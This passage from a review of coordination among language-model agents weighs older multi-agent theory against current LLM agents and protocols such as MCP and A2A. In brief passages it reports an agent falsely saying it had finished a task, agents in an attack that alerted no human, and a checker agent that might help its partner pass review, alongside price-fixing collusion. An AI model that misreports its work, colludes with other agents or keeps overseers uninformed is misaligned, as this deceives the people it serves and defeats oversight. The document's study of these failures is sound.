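In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) compared current agents with ten ideas from earlier research. They judged six to be absent or rarely used: explicit beliefs and intentions, incentives for self-interested agents, negotiation, social norms, records of who is trustworthy, and voting. In their view, the other four exist only in a weak form: communication protocols, joint planning, game theory, and reasoning about others' beliefs.

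One of their examples shows why the form of a message matters. You want to avoid a visitor who arrives at your university tomorrow, so your agent asks the host's agent for the arrival time. You want the host's agent to look the time up, not to ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. An older agent could use a different type of request for each of these actions, but an agent that asks in plain English relies on the other agent to work out which one it means.

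Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that programmers of older systems could build shared objects, called artifacts, that enforce their own rules. A language-model agent's tools, by contrast, are mostly functions with no lasting state. An artifact such as a shared document might let one agent lock a section so that no other agent can edit it. Such a lock might have helped the agents that discarded one another's changes to Bun.

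The other difference is memory. In an older system, a programmer or another agent could add a fact to an agent's store of knowledge, and it would stay there. A language-model agent keeps a new fact only while the fact is in its context, so two agents that reached an agreement yesterday may not have it in context today unless the harness has saved it and shows it to both.

The complaints have continued. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) again criticises designers for putting efficiency ahead of matters such as fairness and trust.

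These position papers and reviews show that a topic is missing from recent work, but not that its absence does harm or that the older methods would help. Some of their conclusions are also too strong. Norms are not always absent, since the agents in the July 2026 incident used rules about ownership and vetoes, and some developers have begun to train models to work together. The best evidence for the critics comes from Relic, whose agents wrote better programs when the harness enforced a team's rules. Dignum and Dignum also say their own research community is partly to blame because it failed to communicate its work.

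### The case for relying on the model

The older methods required a lot of manual work, such as specifying the roles and costs that STEAM's rules relied on. Older agents also communicated in formal languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, that label each message by type, such as a request or a piece of information. Both agents needed the same definitions for everything they might discuss. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) describes these languages as poorly suited to open-ended tasks, because their vocabularies are fixed and a small departure from the expected format can prevent software from reading a message.

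*Nexus* (2025) makes the opposite claim for language models, that they greatly reduce the need for hand-written rules about dialogue and negotiation. In an example from Bădică and colleagues, one agent announces that it will summarise the notes of a meeting, and another understands that it needn't do the same, though no programmer wrote a rule about meeting notes. If a message is unclear, the agents can discuss what it means.

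The strongest form of the argument is that Tambe's pilots needed explicit rules because they had no common sense, whereas a model trained on many accounts of people working together has already learned that someone who finishes a shared job should tell the others. Newer models may apply such knowledge more reliably without anyone having to rewrite a rule. La Malfa and colleagues disagree, but they report that a similar view underlies the agent software of several large companies, whose designers rely on simple workflows and do not train models specifically for teamwork.

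The evidence supports only part of this. The agents in the July 2026 incident clearly had the relevant knowledge, but pairs of agents in CooperBench often failed to act on such knowledge, and a newer model did not eliminate the problem. Bădică and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment shows that agents will work together every time a prompt tells them to. They also cite tests in which language-model agents coordinated well when the right move depended on the rules and surroundings, but less well when it depended on a partner's beliefs.

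Language models seem much better suited to writing rules than to enforcing them. In Relic, the agents propose rules and the harness enforces them. Dignum and Dignum suggest a similar division for a single agent, in which a traditional program would track the goal and check the result while a language model handled the practical details of each step.

### Cooperative AI

Both sides of this dispute mostly discuss agents that are meant to share goals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda that also covers people and machines whose interests partly conflict. It groups the abilities needed for cooperation under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Teamwork research can contribute to all four, but mixed motives make each of them harder.

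Suppose a shop will pay up to $90 to have a crate delivered, and agents for three transport companies can bid for the job. Delivery would cost the companies $40, $55 and $70.

*Understanding* means predicting what others will do and working out what they believe and want. Kaminka and Tambe's pilots inferred plans from the movements of teammates who had no reason to hide anything. But a transport company has a reason to hide its costs, so the shop's agent can't assume that the company's behaviour reflects them accurately.

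*Communication* becomes less trustworthy for the same reason. Pynadath and Tambe proved that teammates should share everything when messages are free. But if the shop's agent reveals that it would pay $90, a company that could do the job for $40 may ask for $89.

In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, *commitment* is between team members who already want the same result. When agents have separate owners, designers must also give each party a reason to keep its word, such as a deposit that it loses if it doesn't deliver. Binding commitments can also do harm. If the shop's agent binds itself to pay no more than $45 just as the cheapest company's agent binds itself to accept no less than $85, they can't make a deal, although any price between $40 and $90 would have left both better off.

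*Institutions* are the rules and organisations that shape how the parties deal with one another. Grosz and Hunsberger required members of a group to follow its decisions, but a self-interested member may try to manipulate how the group decides. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that offers only its owner's favourite time for a meeting, so the others have to accept it. The organiser can require each agent to offer several possible meeting times, and can keep the votes hidden until everyone has voted.

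An auction can give the companies in the delivery example a reason to report their costs honestly. The shop gives the job to the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three companies bid their true costs, the first company wins and receives $55, a profit of $15. It gains nothing by exaggerating, because a bid of $50 would still earn it $55 and a bid of $60 would lose it the job.

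### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divided failures among agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a worse result than they could have by cooperating. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others. Older research is more helpful for some of these failures than for others.

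| Failure | Older results that help | Assumptions that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination: two agents repair the same fault and undo each other's work | The duty to inform; Tambe's rules for messages and repair; Kaminka and Tambe's methods for detecting disagreement | Every agent follows the same rules; agents report accurately what they have done |
| Conflict: a buyer's and a seller's agent miss a deal that would suit both | Rosenschein and Genesereth's work on deals; auctions; penalties for broken promises | Agents share a reward; nobody gains by lying; someone can enforce the deal |
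| Collusion: sellers' agents keep prices high | Methods for inferring a group's plan from its behaviour; public records of promises | Better teamwork is good for everyone; outsiders can understand the agents' messages |

Agents owned by the same organisation can still have conflicting goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) studied the risks within one organisation and included mixed motives among its six main kinds of failure. For example, a company might judge its recruitment agent by how quickly new employees start work and its security agent by how few people have access to sensitive files. Each agent could do well by its own measure while new employees wait weeks for access to the files they need. The company can fix this by changing the measures, but only if it notices the conflict.

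Reid and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same faults, all three may miss it one time in ten.

Collusion differs from the other two failures because better cooperation can make it worse. Suppose the company with costs of $55 agrees to bid $75. The cheapest company still wins the delivery job, but the second-lowest bid is now $70, so the shop pays $15 more and the two companies can split the extra money. Agents that keep their promises and tell each other about problems would be good at maintaining such an arrangement. Dafoe and colleagues noted that cooperation can harm those it leaves out and undermine useful competition.

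The same difficulty arises when a company uses one agent to check another. The company wants them to work together on correcting mistakes but not on hiding them. In a SharedPlan, each member intends that its partners succeed, and a checker with that intention might help its partner pass the check. The designer therefore has to decide who belongs to the team and what each member owes to people outside it. Most teamwork theories leave the second question open. It matters in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents kept one another informed but alerted no human.

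### Promises that outsiders can check

Suppose the winning company's agent commits to delivering the crate and then stops trying. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, the agent may give up if it believes delivery has become impossible, as long as it tries to tell the shop. The shop can see whether a message arrived, but not what the agent believed or intended, so the company could always claim that its agent had met the definition.

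The FIPA standard for agent messages had a similar weakness. It allowed an agent to inform another of something only if the sender believed it, but the receiver could not check what the sender believed. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) brought together nine researchers who disagreed about much else but agreed that this standard was unsuitable for open systems, where different parties build the agents. They also agreed that the meaning of messages in such systems must rest on public, social facts instead of private mental states.

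The main alternative is a public commitment, which has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. When the transport company offers to deliver the crate in return for payment, its message creates C(company, shop, shop pays, company delivers). Once the shop pays, the company owes the delivery, and once it delivers, the commitment ends. If the agreement includes a deadline, anyone who can see the messages, the payment and the delivery record can tell whether the company has broken its promise, without knowing what its agent believed.

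This makes the promise easier to check, but it loses a duty that joint commitment includes. If the truck breaks down, a jointly committed agent that learns it can't deliver has to tell the shop. With only a public commitment to deliver, the parties would have to add that duty and tie it to something visible, for example by requiring a warning by one o'clock if the truck has not left by noon.

Chopra and colleagues raised several difficulties. Frank Dignum warned that flexible protocols based on the meaning of messages take more computation, and that some applications may not need the flexibility. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that commitments alone could explain communication. Jamal Bentahar argued that listing everything agents may do quickly becomes unmanageable, so protocols should instead list what agents may not do. He also pointed out that most work on protocols does not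 tell an agent which permitted message to send, or when. Amit Chopra noted that messages can cross in transit, so a customer may conclude that a merchant owes a delivery while the merchant concludes that it doesn't.

A defender of the older theories could also say they answer a different question. Levesque and colleagues explained how a committed team member should behave. A designer who builds the whole team can inspect each agent's stored beliefs, and an agent needs some idea of what its partner knows to choose a useful message. Private beliefs are therefore still useful for designing a team member, though public commitments are better for agreements between owners who can't inspect each other's software.

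### What current protocols specify

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, show how software can check an agreement's messages before anyone builds the agents. In their example, a buyer and a seller use three messages. For each one, the protocol lists the information that the sender must already have and the information that the message creates:

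| Message | Sender must already have | Message creates |
|---|---|---|
| Request, from buyer | Nothing | Order number, item |
| Shipment, from seller | Order number, item | Delivery status |
| Payment, from buyer | Order number, item | Record of payment |

The protocol allows either payment or shipment to come first. The seller can even ship if the payment arrives before the request, because the payment message also contains the order number and item. The two sides can send and receive all the messages in 12 possible orders. The checking program confirmed that the exchange can always finish and that no two messages can create conflicting versions of the same information.

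The researchers then introduced a mistake by making the shipment message create the record of payment instead of the delivery status. The program found that the buyer and seller could now create two different payment records at once, and that the exchange could never finish because no message created a delivery status. Each check took about a thousandth of a second.

In one of their systems, an adapter sits between the agent and the network and lets through only messages that the protocol allows at that moment. The agent decides what to do, and the adapter enforces the rules, much as Relic's harness does. This design would suit language-model agents, though Chopra, Christie and Singh say that getting agents to reason about such protocols remains a challenge. The adapter also can't check whether the seller packed the right item.

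The protocols now common among language-model agents specify less about the parties' obligations to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to find and use tools. A server lists its tools, an agent asks to use one, and the server runs it and returns the result. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes a description of its abilities, and other agents can send it tasks and follow their status, such as "working", "completed" or "failed". According to *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025), such protocols organise an exchange that still takes place in natural language.

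A2A therefore specifies how an agent reports that a task is complete, but not what counts as completing it or what the agent must do if the report is wrong. The agent in CooperBench that falsely reported adding two parameters could have sent a valid "completed" status, and someone would still have had to check the file to catch the false report.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) argues that standard protocols will be critical as these systems grow, but builders may not agree on one. Bădică and colleagues describe Agora, a proposal to let language-model agents choose a protocol for each situation. In August 2025, they considered Agora to be at a very early stage and compared its prospects with the failed attempt to make FIPA a common standard.

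In the 2013 discussion, Munindar Singh suggested that researchers give up on a single general-purpose language and help each community of users develop its own standard. This has begun in payments, for example. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A shop or bank can check such a record without knowing the agent's beliefs, although the record can't show whether the agent chose well.
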